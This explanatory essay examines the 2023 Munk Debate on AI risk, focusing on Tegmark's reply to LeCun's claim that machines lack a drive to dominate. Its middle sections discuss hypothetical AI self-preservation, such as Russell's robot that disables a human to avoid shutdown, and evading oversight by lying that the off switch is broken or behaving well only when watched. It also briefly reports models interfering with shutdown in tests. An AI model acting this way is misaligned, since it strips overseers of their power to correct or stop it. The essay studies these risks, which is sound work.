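# Tegmark's reply to the anthropomorphism objection in the 2023 Munk Debate on AI

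## The debate and the claim that AI lacks a drive to dominate

The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Four AI researchers debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat", with Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark for it and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell against. Part of their disagreement was about motives. LeCun holds that people who fear an AI takeover project a human urge to dominate onto machines. Tegmark replies that a machine needs only a goal to be dangerous, not urges or feelings. LeCun had been having much the same argument with colleagues since at least 2019.

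### The event and the vote

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, founded Mila, Quebec's AI institute. He, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. Mitchell, who works on AI and cognitive science, was a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had moved into machine learning, was also president of the Future of Life Institute. In its event listing, *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Munk Debates credited him with leading, alongside Elon Musk, a recent open letter that called for a moratorium on large AI language models.

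Each speaker had six minutes to open and three for a rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk. It covers any risk that threatens the early extinction of Earth's intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. It can therefore include a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. In an interview before the debate, Mitchell had used the term more narrowly, to mean something that would kill essentially all of humanity.

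Before the speeches, 67% of the audience backed the motion and 33% opposed it, while 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands, provisionally treated the result as a draw and promised ticket holders a ballot by email. The email vote was 64% for and 36% against, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

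We can't judge any single argument from a shift that small. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, noted that nobody knew how many people had returned a ballot. If nobody changed sides but 60% of the motion's supporters and 68% of its opponents replied, the count would still have come out at 64% to 36%. Even if the drop was real, it was a net change over an evening that also covered terrorism, disinformation, jobs and regulation, and the published result gives totals only for the motion.

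The motion was also loose enough for people with the same view to vote differently. *Munk Debate on AI*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, pairs Tegmark's remark that his side was only arguing that the risk "is not zero percent" with LeCun's remark that it was "negligible". A listener who put the risk at one in a million could have agreed with both men.

### Two objections that sound alike

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings, motives and intentions, to things that are not human. In an interview with Griffiths before the debate, published by the Canadian news site The Hub, Mitchell said that people project agency and goals onto AI systems even when the systems have none. Now that machines answer in ordinary language, she said, "it's really hard not to see them as thinking".

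The anthropomorphism objection is that people who fear an AI takeover wrongly credit machines with human drives, above all a drive to dominate. A drive here is a built-in motive, such as the urge for status or survival. In humans, such motives come from evolution.

LeCun and Mitchell both made objections of this kind. LeCun claims that machines will have no drive to dominate, while Mitchell claims that AI systems have no goals of their own at all ("They don't want anything", as she told Griffiths). LeCun could hardly say the same of the machines he hopes to see, since his proposed design would give them explicit objectives. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview from after his time as Meta's chief AI scientist, he also said there was "no question in my mind" that machines would one day match humans in every domain. Mitchell was talking about the systems of 2023,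 and she regarded superhuman AI as too remote to plan around.

The difference affects what would count as evidence against each view. An AI system that reliably steered towards some outcome of its own would count against Mitchell's view, but not against LeCun's if the outcome was harmless. A machine that took control of something without any drive to dominate would be a problem for LeCun.

### LeCun's evolutionary argument

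LeCun made his case in the Hub interview, in a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, and in a 2023 social media post about which species will be the "apex species" once AI is smarter than people. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. The human wish to dominate is a drive that evolution built in, because humans are a social species that lives in hierarchies.
2. Baboons and chimpanzees, which also live in hierarchies, share the drive. Orangutans are intelligent too, but they are not a social species, and they lack it.
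3. Among humans, the people who seek power are generally not the smartest.
4. So the drive to dominate comes from a species' social past and not from its intelligence.
5. Machines have no such past. Natural selection did not shape them; engineers build them and choose their goals.
6. So a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and still have no wish to dominate anyone.

LeCun concludes from this that superhuman AI will stay subservient to people.

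*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by LeCun and Zador, has the most careful account of why intelligence does not imply a drive to dominate. LeCun and Zador define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, but the goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which favoured survival and reproduction and built both into the nervous system as instincts. Intelligence served those ends much as horns and claws did, and horns do not make an animal want to fight. LeCun and Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because intelligence was key to social dominance in the history of primates. An AI system never had to survive, so its intelligence can serve whatever goal people set.

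This is a persuasive explanation of why films about murderous computers feel plausible. The animal evidence is more mixed than LeCun made it sound in Toronto. He told Griffiths, "Orangutans don't have any desire to dominate anybody", but four years earlier he and Zador had written that male orangutans occasionally fight over females. They had also reported that female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance and the strongest mate. In their view, dominance-seeking correlates better with testosterone than with intelligence.

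If male and female orangutans are about equally clever and only the males fight, then intelligence is not what makes them fight, which supports one half of LeCun's argument. But orangutans live largely solitary lives, so life in a hierarchy cannot be the whole explanation either, which weakens the other half. The males fight because they want something that only one of them can have.

LeCun's remark about the smartest people is weaker. He gave Griffiths no data for it and said only that international politics supplies "plenty of examples". Even if the remark is true, it compares members of one species who differ rather little in ability. When a commenter raised the same point, von Wendt replied that the smartest people may not be in power but the smartest species certainly is.

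LeCun's "apex species" post also compares AI to human staff. Politicians and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, and most of those staff have no desire to take over. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* quotes the conclusion: "We will design AI to be like the supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member." In another post, which Futurism reported, LeCun asked why anybody should feel threatened by leading smarter machines when leading smarter people is so common. The comparison shows that smarter people can work under less smart ones. But human staff have roughly human abilities, can lose their jobs, and live under the same laws as their bosses. Those facts may explain their good behaviour as much as a lack of ambition does.

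The word "design" in that sentence also changes the argument. The 2019 article predicts that machines will lack the drive by default because they did not evolve. The 2023 post promises that people will build machines that defer to them. Biology can support the prediction, but it has no bearing on whether engineers can keep the promise, which depends on LeCun's answer that people choose the goals and can build in limits.

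### Does the conclusion follow?

The subtitle of the 2019 article gives the inference: because AI "never needed to evolve", it has no survival instinct, and so lacks the urge to dominate that grows out of one. Alex Turner, a researcher who has tried to work out mathematically when seeking power is a machine's best strategy, objected in his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* and others that even if evolution produces a survival instinct, it doesn't follow that something that didn't evolve will lack one. (Turner calls the mistake affirming the consequent, but it is usually called denying the antecedent.) LeCun and Zador's own list of adaptations includes a counterexample to this pattern of reasoning, the ability to fly, which evolution gave to birds and which aircraft have without having evolved.

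A more charitable reading of the subtitle is that if evolution is the only known source of survival instincts, its absence is decent evidence, though not proof, that those instincts will be absent too. Most everyday reasoning about causes works like this. But this argument assumes that nothing else could produce the same behaviour, and LeCun and Zador do not defend that assumption in the article.

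AI may not stay outside evolution. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) discusses a warning from the Hungarian biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the Belgian AI researcher Luc Steels that AI capable of evolving might pose risks long before it reached human-level intelligence. Selection occurs when copies vary and differ in how well they persist and spread, and software can meet that condition. Selection would then favour whatever kept a system running and copied, whether or not an engineer had asked for it. The warning is about a possible kind of AI and is not evidence that any existing system has acquired a survival instinct. But LeCun treats "machines will not have evolved" as a fixed fact, and this possibility makes it a forecast.

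Turner credits the article with asking one good question, which is why an AI's objective must reward seeking power if people choose that objective. He thinks the two sides should have debated how likely it is, given the world as it is and the objectives a machine might plausibly have, that gaining power is the best way to pursue those objectives, or that a machine learns to behave as if it were. On his site, TurnTrout, he later added a caution that his review had treated the reward signals used in training as if they specified a system's goals, which he now considers a serious misconception. Rewards shape what a system becomes, but the system need not end up with reward as its goal. The caution also suggests that setting an AI's goals may be harder than LeCun and Zador's phrase "whatever goals we set" implies.

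### The hidden premise

Even if LeCun is right about all of the biology and superhuman machines will have no wish to dominate anyone, concluding that they will not take control requires another premise, that only a drive to dominate could lead a machine to do so. LeCun does not state this premise in the interview or the article, and his opponents reject it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, attacked it on the day the 2019 article appeared, in a comment thread under LeCun's link to it. LessWrong preserves the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell asked readers to imagine a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance *p*, however small, that a nearby human will switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If delivered coffee is worth 1, the robot's expected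 reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better for any *p* above zero. The robot was not given a survival instinct or a desire for power. Staying switched on is an instrumental subgoal, which it pursues only because doing so helps it fetch the coffee.

Zador replied that a real robot would be taking a considerable risk, because humans would retaliate. This is a fair objection to the toy model, but the model can easily include that risk. If attacking the human carries a chance *r* of ending the mission, pressing the button is worth 1 − *r*, and the robot should press it only when *r* is smaller than *p*. A weak robot among watchful people would therefore leave the button alone. But it would do so because of the odds, not because it lacks a drive to dominate, and a more capable machine might face better odds.

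LeCun's main response was that designers would have to be extraordinarily foolish to leave out safeguards, which is again a point about engineering. He also answered the premise directly, writing that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", since otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would show domination behaviour. Orangutans are a poor test of this, because an animal that lives largely alone has little to gain by ruling others of its kind. If it does not try, that shows only that domination would not serve its ends. When orangutans do have something to gain, as when males compete for a female, they fight, according to LeCun and Zador's own article.

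In his pre-debate interview, Tegmark gave the example of humans cutting down rainforest for money and driving other species to extinction, mostly as a by-product. The loggers did not need to want to dominate the animals that lived there. His example of a heat-seeking missile, which pursues a target and feels nothing, illustrates the same point for a machine.

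## Tegmark's reply: a machine can have a goal without feelings

Tegmark had used the missile example before the Toronto debate, against a slightly different objection.

### Where the example comes from

The written version is in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, an unsigned page on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads. One of the myths it lists is that machines can't have goals. The reply is that a heat-seeking missile's behaviour "is most economically explained as a goal to hit a target", and that nobody chased by one would be reassured by the claim that machines can't have goals. Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) makes the same argument in its opening chapter.

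Tegmark also used the missile example some years before the Munk Debate, on a panel with LeCun transcribed in the World Science Festival's *Teach Your Robots Well*. The philosopher Susan Schneider had just argued that people shouldn't assume an intelligent machine feels anything. Tegmark agreed, and called the fear of machines becoming conscious and then turning evil a "total red herring". If a heat-seeking missile is chasing you, he said, it makes no difference how it feels about the chase: "You only care about what it does". He added that consciousness matters enormously for ethics, because without it he could not say what is wrong with torture.

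Earlier on the same panel, LeCun had made his usual case that intelligence brings no desire to take over. Tegmark agreed that the Terminator story was silly but gave other reasons for concern. He said that a company that could replace 40,000 engineers with 40,000 faster AIs would gain a vast amount of power, and that machines that could do everything people do might also build better machines. He used the missile example later, to answer a different objection, that a machine has to be conscious before it can be a threat. Mitchell's claim that AI systems don't want anything is much closer to the myth on the institute's page than LeCun's objection is.

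Tegmark spoke first in Toronto, so his opening remarks about goals were not a reply to anything LeCun had said that evening. According to Video Highlight's summary, he described superhuman AI as better than people at all intelligent tasks, including goal-oriented behaviour, persuasion, hiring people, starting companies and scientific research. He also said it might be an alien kind of intelligence, without human emotions or empathy. Griffiths later asked why an AI system would intend to harm anyone. A speaker the summary does not name, probably Tegmark, answered that harm can come from malicious users, or from goals that people set without foreseeing the consequences. The summary does not mention the missile example, so it is uncertain whether Tegmark used it on stage.

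### What the missile does

A sensor in the missile's nose detects infrared radiation and measures the direction it comes from. A guidance computer works out a correction and moves the fins. The missile turns, the sensor measures again, and the loop repeats many times a second until impact. Many guided missiles use a rule called proportional navigation:

*a* = *N* × *V* × *ω*

Here *a* is the sideways acceleration that the computer commands, *V* is the speed at which the missile closes on the target, *ω* is the rate at which the line of sight to the target rotates, and *N* is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If the distance is shrinking and the line of sight is not rotating, the missile and the target are on a collision course. In that case *ω* is zero, so the missile keeps flying straight. The rule contains no term for an aircraft or for hitting one.

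Still, "it is trying to hit the target" is the best short description of what the missile does. An engineer who described only sensor readings and fin angles would need a new description for every flight. Knowing the goal is enough to predict that the missile will turn left if the aircraft does, which is most of what a pilot needs to know.

The behaviour also shows what the goal is. An older missile may turn away from an aircraft to follow a flare, because the flare gives off more heat. So the missile's goal is to steer towards heat, even though its designers wanted it to destroy aircraft.

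A goal in this behavioural sense is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, whether or not the system feels or wants anything. People's goals usually also involve drives, emotions or conscious purposes. Someone who goes out to buy bread is hungry, may be irritated at having to go out, and knows what she is going out for. She also has a goal in the behavioural sense, because she will take another street if one is closed. The missile has only that kind of goal. Even in people, steering doesn't always need awareness. Tegmark pointed out at the World Science Festival that his brain regulates his heartbeat without his being conscious of it.

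The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance, which is also the title of his 1987 book. You take the intentional stance towards something when you treat it as if it had beliefs and desires, work out what it ought to do given them, and predict that it will do that. Dennett contrasted this with predicting from the laws of physics or from what a thing's designers built it to do. One of his main examples was a chess computer. Hardly anyone could predict its moves by tracing currents through its circuits, but you can predict many of them by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules.

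Dennett also held that if the stance predicts a system's behaviour richly and reliably, there is no deeper fact about whether the system *really* has beliefs and desires. Tegmark does not need this stronger claim, and many philosophers reject it. They would say the missile only behaves as if it had a goal. Peter Tse, a neuroscientist on the festival panel, made a similar distinction about art when he called a machine's painting "as if" creativity. Tegmark can accept this distinction for goals, because the missile flies to the same place whether or not its goal is real.

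### Does everything have a goal?

A definition this broad might include things that don't have goals. Most rivers reach the sea, but it would be odd to call that their goal. One way to check whether something has a goal is to see what happens when it is blocked. If a river runs into a closed basin, the water collects in a lake rather than climbing a low ridge to reach the sea on the other side. We can already predict this from the fact that water flows downhill, without assuming that the river has the goal of reaching the sea.

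It makes slightly more sense to say that a thermostat has a goal. If someone opens a window in winter, the thermostat runs the heating for longer, so it keeps the room at the set temperature despite the cold air. But it has one sensor and one switch, and an explanation of how the switch works is about as short as an explanation that gives the thermostat a goal. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat has no other way to warm the room.

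A chess program's goal explains much more about its behavior. An amateur playing a strong program can be nearly certain that it will win without being able to predict its next move. If the amateur blocks one plan, the program finds another.

Goals in this sense come in degrees, depending on how many kinds of obstacle a system can get around and how many different means it can use. The missile is much closer to the thermostat than to the chess program, because it can only steer. The systems that worry Tegmark are well beyond the chess program, because their means would include money, software and other people.

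### The argument in steps

Tegmark's reply, put together from the institute's page and his talks, runs roughly like this:

1. Whether a machine harms people depends on what it does.
2. A machine can steer reliably towards an outcome without feelings, awareness or a drive to dominate.
3. If that outcome conflicts with what people need, the machine may harm them in the course of bringing it about, without any malice.
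4. The more capable the machine is, the harder it will be for people to stop it.
5. So a very capable machine whose goal conflicts with ours could do enormous harm without feeling anything or wishing to dominate anyone.

The Future of Life Institute supports the first step with the example of a driverless car. If one hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car is conscious. This is hard to dispute, but feelings might affect what a machine does, so the institute's page goes too far when it calls consciousness irrelevant to AI risk. Tse argued on the festival panel that consciousness exists to give the planning parts of the brain a model of the world. He could not see how a system that had never felt pain could understand what people mean by it. If he is right, an unfeeling machine might be worse at predicting people, and so easier to stop, but also worse at recognising when it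 was hurting them.

LeCun disagreed with Tegmark about emotions more directly. He told the same panel that he did not think anyone could build an autonomous intelligent machine without emotions. By "autonomous" he meant that the machine decides for itself what to do. He excluded self-driving cars, and would presumably exclude missiles.

This apparent challenge to the second step may be mostly a difference over words. LeCun compared the emotional part of such a machine to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that in his account compute whether we are happy and so drive our behaviour. A machine could have a component that scores outcomes and drives its behaviour without feeling anything. LeCun also said that hardwiring drives by hand to match human values would probably be "very difficult", and that people would have to train machines to behave well. Much like Tegmark, he therefore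 treats the choice of goals as the hard part.

The missile example supports only the second step. For the third, Tegmark usually uses an example about ants. In a video for Big Think, he says that he doesn't hate ants or go out of his way to step on them. But if he were in charge of a hydroelectric dam and saw an anthill in the valley he was about to flood, it would be "tough luck for the ants".

The argument is about unfeeling machines that harm people as a side effect of doing something else, and neither example fully fits. The missile feels nothing but was built to destroy things, while the dam builder means no harm but is a human being with the usual human drives. Russell's coffee-fetching robot does fit, but it is imaginary.

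### Who is anthropomorphising?

Tegmark's remark about alien minds suggests a second reply to LeCun's evolutionary argument. Human empathy also evolved, so if it is a mistake to expect human ambition from a machine, it should also be a mistake to expect human kindness.

Bengio made a similar point when he told The Hub that researchers might reproduce our intellectual abilities without "all of the guardrails that evolution has put in us", and that the resulting systems would be hard to predict. During the debate, a speaker for the motion said it was naive to think that a smarter AI would automatically care about humans. On this view, it is anthropomorphic to expect a clever machine to be considerate.

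Tegmark's reply works well against one position LeCun took in the debate, which von Wendt summarised as the view that intelligence is generally beneficial. It is much weaker against LeCun's engineering proposal, because he wants to build empathy into machines and does not expect it to appear by itself.

It is also unclear how alien AI minds will be. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they could pick up human patterns of behaviour, both considerate and domineering, without having evolved. This makes it harder for both LeCun and Tegmark to argue that an AI would lack either kind of behaviour because it did not evolve.

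### The limits of the missile

The missile is a counterexample to the claim that a machine without emotions can't be dangerous, but it doesn't show that AI would take control of anything. A missile can do only one thing, and people choose where to aim it. It doesn't gather resources, copy itself or resist being disarmed.

The missile doesn't try to survive, since reaching its goal usually destroys it. LeCun could use it to support his own side, as a machine that pursues a goal relentlessly without protecting itself or seeking power. To argue that a machine with a goal would seek power, Tegmark also needs the claim that power is useful for most goals. Von Wendt thought Tegmark and Bengio should have introduced that idea at the start of the debate.

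Tim Scarfe and David Foster, who discussed the debate on a podcast, criticized Tegmark's argument more broadly. Tegmark had said in his opening that technology's "blast radius" keeps growing, from rocks to bombs to nuclear and biological weapons, and that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. According to the episode description on Chartable, Scarfe and Foster thought he gave no credible mechanism for this and relied on speculation about future technology. They also found LeCun's arguments too broad and lacking in specifics.

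The criticism is fair when applied to the missile example. The institute's page is only slightly more specific. It mentions that a superhuman AI might be able to outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders, invent weapons and pay people who don't know what they are working for, but it doesn't explain how a badly chosen goal would lead to human extinction.

Tegmark's critics were still asking for such an account two years later. In a November 2025 debate, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, the policy analyst Dean Ball said he had not seen persuasive evidence of how extinction would work "mechanically". He accepted that AI might pose catastrophic risks in cybersecurity and biology, but thought the case for extinction was much less developed. Tegmark replied that nobody could have seen an extinction and still be there to talk about it. That is true, but it doesn't answer Ball's question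 about how extinction would happen.

A better answer comes from the chess program. An amateur knows he will lose to it without knowing the moves, and it would be unreasonable to demand the moves before believing that he will lose. But his confidence rests on thousands of games between people and machines, and no such record exists for a contest between humanity and a superhuman AI. The answer works if we already accept that the machine would outperform us at everything that matters, and Scarfe, Foster and Ball can reasonably ask for evidence of that.

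### Two routes that need no motive in the machine

The anthropomorphism objection applies to less of Tegmark's case than it seems to. In his interview with The Hub, he described three ways AI could wipe people out, and only one of them, which he called rogue AI, involves a machine pursuing a goal that conflicts with ours.

Tegmark also raised malicious use. He asked Griffiths to imagine an AI that always obeys its owner, and then to imagine that the owner is the kind of person who commits a mass shooting. The human supplies the motive, so the machine needs no drives of its own, and its perfect obedience makes the danger worse. LeCun's promise that people will build subservient machines doesn't remove this danger, because a subservient machine is what this owner wants.

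LeCun answered that people have had countermeasures against bad actors for as long as they have had technology. He said the good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have more powerful AI. Mitchell thought malicious use was the other side's only plausible scenario, but doubted that AI would give bad actors a uniquely powerful weapon. Neither answer depends on whether machines have drives, because both are about the balance between attack and defence.

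In Tegmark's remaining scenario, people lose control through competition. He argued that superhuman AI would by definition do every job better than people, including making decisions. Companies that kept human chief executives would lose to companies that didn't, and the same would happen to armies with human generals and countries with human governments. People would gradually hand over control, through decisions that each seemed sensible, until they were neither in charge nor needed. This could happen without any machine wanting power, because competition between people would be enough to drive it.

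Mitchell told Griffiths that she saw no evidence that AI would become capable and autonomous enough for this. During the debate, a speaker pointed out that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their agency. Tegmark's side replied that earlier machines had left people with something they could still do better.

The argument has a gap even if the machines are superhuman. If they are all obedient, their owners can still overrule them, so control is lost for good only if no single company or country can bear what it would lose by taking it back. Tegmark also moved rather quickly from people being unnecessary to people dying out. He told Griffiths only that it was "pretty obvious" that this "could end badly". He may not need the step to extinction, because a permanent loss of control could be enough under Bostrom's definition of existential risk.

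## LeCun's answer: people choose the goals and can build in limits

LeCun can accept that a machine with a goal but no feelings might be dangerous. He answers that people will choose the goal and can add limits to it, test the result on weak machines, and fix what goes wrong before building stronger ones.

### The turbojet analogy

LeCun told The Hub before the debate that AI safety is "just another engineering problem". He said that asking in 2023 how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe, because nobody had invented the architecture yet. Engineers later put enormous effort into making jet engines reliable, and people now fly without worrying about them. He expected AI safety to take the same kind of long, hard work.

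He used the comparison on stage too, according to Video Highlight. Engineers would begin with a system about as smart as a mouse, add safety measures and check that it behaved properly before going further. In the interview he added that early systems would run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where people could switch them off. He said people wouldn't build superhuman AI if nobody could make it safe. As precedents he cited nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered rocket, which people abandoned because they were too dangerous.

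The plan requires people to find each fault while it is still easy to fix, but not to foresee every fault. The LessWrong commentary *Munk Debate on AI* defends the plan, suggesting that an empirical, step-by-step approach may be the most realistic path to safe AI.

Tegmark had already objected in his opening remarks that step-by-step refinement may work for weaker technologies, but not for one as powerful as superhuman AI. The method works only if people can recover from the failures they learn from. Jet engines became safe partly because engineers could study the crashes, and in 2019 LeCun listed early jetliners that lost their wings among the mistakes to expect from a new technology.

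LeCun expects those failures to be small because the early machines will be weak. But some faults may not show up in a weak machine. A mouse-level system can't work out that its operators are about to switch it off, so testing it reveals little about what a system that can work this out would do. Unlike a jet engine, a more capable system might also behave differently because engineers are watching it.

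### Objective-driven AI

LeCun calls his design objective-driven AI. On stage he said that a set of objectives and safety constraints would control the system's behaviour, and that engineers could hardwire emotions such as empathy into it. He had described much of the machinery in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It works roughly like this:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
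2. The system generates a possible sequence of actions.
3. A world model, a learned simulator of how the world changes, predicts where those actions would lead.
4. A cost module scores the predicted outcome. Failing at the task raises the cost, and so does breaking a safety limit.
5. The system searches for the sequence with the lowest cost and acts on it.

In simplified form, the system picks the actions *a* that minimise

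*C*(*a*) = *T*(*a*) + *G*(*a*)

where *T* measures how far the predicted outcome falls short of the task and *G* is the charge for breaking limits. An absolute ban is a limit with an infinite charge.

LeCun's system would keep its goals in a separate component that engineers could edit, and the system would check every plan against built-in limits before acting. A language model has no such component and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

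The emotions are part of the cost module, which has two halves. The intrinsic cost measures the system's present discomfort, much as pain and hunger do in animals. The critic learns to predict future discomfort, and LeCun compares its output to fear and elation. Empathy would be a term that raises the cost when the system perceives a person in pain. *Do LLMs Understand*, Thoughtful Technologist's summary of a later panel, reports that he still describes emotions as the anticipation of outcomes.

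### The coffee robot

Russell's coffee robot, which disables a human who might switch it off, illustrates instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different final goals tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation and gaining resources. Bengio made this argument to The Hub when Griffiths asked why an AI would want to harm us. He said that surviving helps an AI achieve almost any goal, and that a system that needs to survive may also need to control its environment, including the people in it.

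In an invented example, the robot earns 100 points for delivering coffee and nothing for failing. It succeeds 95% of the time if it blocks its off switch and 80% if it doesn't. Blocking is therefore worth 95 points on average and leaving the switch alone is worth 80, so a robot that only maximises its average score blocks it. If the designers subtract 20 points for blocking, blocking is worth only 75, so the robot leaves the switch alone. Any penalty above 15 points reverses the decision.

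LeCun gave essentially this answer to Russell in the 2019 thread, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He said that "simple terms in the objective" would easily prevent the behaviour, and compared leaving them out to building cars without brakes. The arithmetic supports his answer, since a robot can have a goal and still let people switch it off.

However, the penalty has to be large enough in every situation the robot meets. The robot blocks the switch whenever

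*V* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) > *P*

where *V* is the value of success, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the chances of success with and without blocking, and *P* is the penalty. If a nervous new owner switches the robot off so often that *p*₀ falls to 50%, blocking is worth 75 points and not blocking is worth 50, so a 20-point penalty no longer works. It also fails if the errand is worth 200 points. An absolute ban would deal with both cases, and LeCun's talk of constraints suggests that he might prefer one.

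Even if the designers ban blocking, they have to specify what counts as blocking. If they ban touching the switch, the robot could lock the kitchen door or tell its owner that the switch is broken. They could instead train a classifier to recognise blocking from examples. Suppose the classifier catches 99% of the ways to do it, and the robot's search turns up 1,000 of them. About ten will be wrongly classed as harmless. A system that searches for the easiest plan will tend to choose one of those ten, and a better search will find such mistakes more reliably.

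If training also produces the goal, there may be no line of code where anyone can add the penalty. Engineers can reward a model for leaving the switch alone, but Turner's caution about rewards implies that the model may learn to leave it alone only when somebody is watching.

LeCun also said that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a task with a clear end, but another commenter had asked about an AI told to make as much money as possible in the stock market, which is a task with no end. LeCun argued that a second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Above all, he argued that people could change a machine's objective when problems appeared, and that this would be easier than reforming a person because engineers can edit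 the machine directly.

LeCun's example was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier. Russell said this proved his own point, since the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun called the story unremarkable because bad side effects had emerged and people had corrected them. They agreed about what had happened, but not about whether people would get the chance to correct such a mistake with a much more capable machine.

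Bengio told LeCun in the same Facebook thread that he worried a system smarter than people might foil their attempts to set its objective. LeCun replied that people could build equally powerful systems to set it, "sort of like the discriminator in GANs". In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio, who had helped to invent GANs, answered that such discriminators tend to be biased. If you hold the discriminator fixed and train the other network against it, that network ends up producing a single kind of output that scores well. Researchers had therefore already run into the problem with the robot's classifier in practice.

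Bengio still thought that people might solve the problem. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was unwilling to take the remaining risk.

### What would go into the cost module?

A month before the debate, Steven Byrnes (2023) published the most detailed criticism of LeCun's design, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes, who works full-time on AI safety, shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how AI will develop and accepts that a safe version of the design may be possible. But he argues that the design's safety depends on its intrinsic cost, and that LeCun's paper barely explains what that cost should include.

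The paper suggests drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes argues that each could give a machine a reason to escape human control. For instance, if a low battery counts as hunger, the machine is better off if it can recharge without anyone's permission. Removing these drives might not help, because the system may need curiosity to learn. A useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, also creates the same incentive to escape control.

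The paper also proposes social drives, including pleasure in human company and praise, and discomfort at human pain. Byrnes guesses that engineers would have people label videos for these things, train a network on the labels and fix it inside the cost module. The system could then get a superb score by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin, so that they thanked it constantly. He doesn't predict that outcome, but he argues that the system would search for situations where the score doesn't match its designers' intentions, and that nobody knows how to make a learned score stay reliable under such a search. The critic's predictions could also be wrong for plans unlike any it was trained on.

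Byrnes acknowledges that he had to invent the details of the scheme he attacks. A reply on the same forum, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might meet the objections. So Byrnes hasn't shown that objective-driven AI can't be safe. But LeCun was offering an untested design as a reason not to worry. He told Griffiths that it was a potential solution "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." Moments later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

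The paper is also in tension with what LeCun wrote in 2019, when his main safeguard was that people could quickly change a machine's objective. The 2022 paper requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable, even from outside, to stop the system drifting towards bad behaviour. That would prevent people from correcting a mistaken objective as well as from tampering with a good one. Perhaps LeCun means that engineers could still replace the module between versions, but they would then need the machine not to resist.

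### Would a machine resist?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow offers LeCun some support. Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence holds that because survival, resources and so on would be useful for many goals, intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. A machine asked to fetch milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by stopping to gather resources.

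Gallow then tries to calculate how strong the convergence is. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and represents her desires as a function that gives a number to every way the world might turn out. He picks the function at random and asks what Sia would choose if she were perfectly rational. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. He does find a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires or keep more options open later. He thinks this gives at best weak support to the idea that superintelligent AI would lead to catastrophe by default.

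The coffee example obscures this point because it stipulates that blocking the switch is useful and has no downside. But developers won't pick goals at random either. They want systems that finish long and valuable tasks, and staying switched on helps with most of those. They also want systems that obey them, which would make a system less likely to resist being switched off. We can't tell from Gallow's calculation which effect is stronger.

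The bias towards keeping present desires is a problem for LeCun, whose plan relies on people changing a machine's objectives. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, disputes this bias, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, there is one less theoretical reason to expect a machine to resist such changes, although a trained machine need not behave like an ideally rational one. Gallow asks for less speculation and more empirical work. Researchers have since tested whether language models resist being switched off. Some models interfered with the shutdown, but ambiguous instructions might explain this just as well as a tendency towards self-preservation.

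### Does proposing a solution concede the problem?

Bengio told LeCun on stage that it was interesting to hear him propose solutions, because this meant "there is a problem that needs to be fixed". LeCun could reply that turbojets also had problems that needed fixing, without anyone calling them an existential threat.

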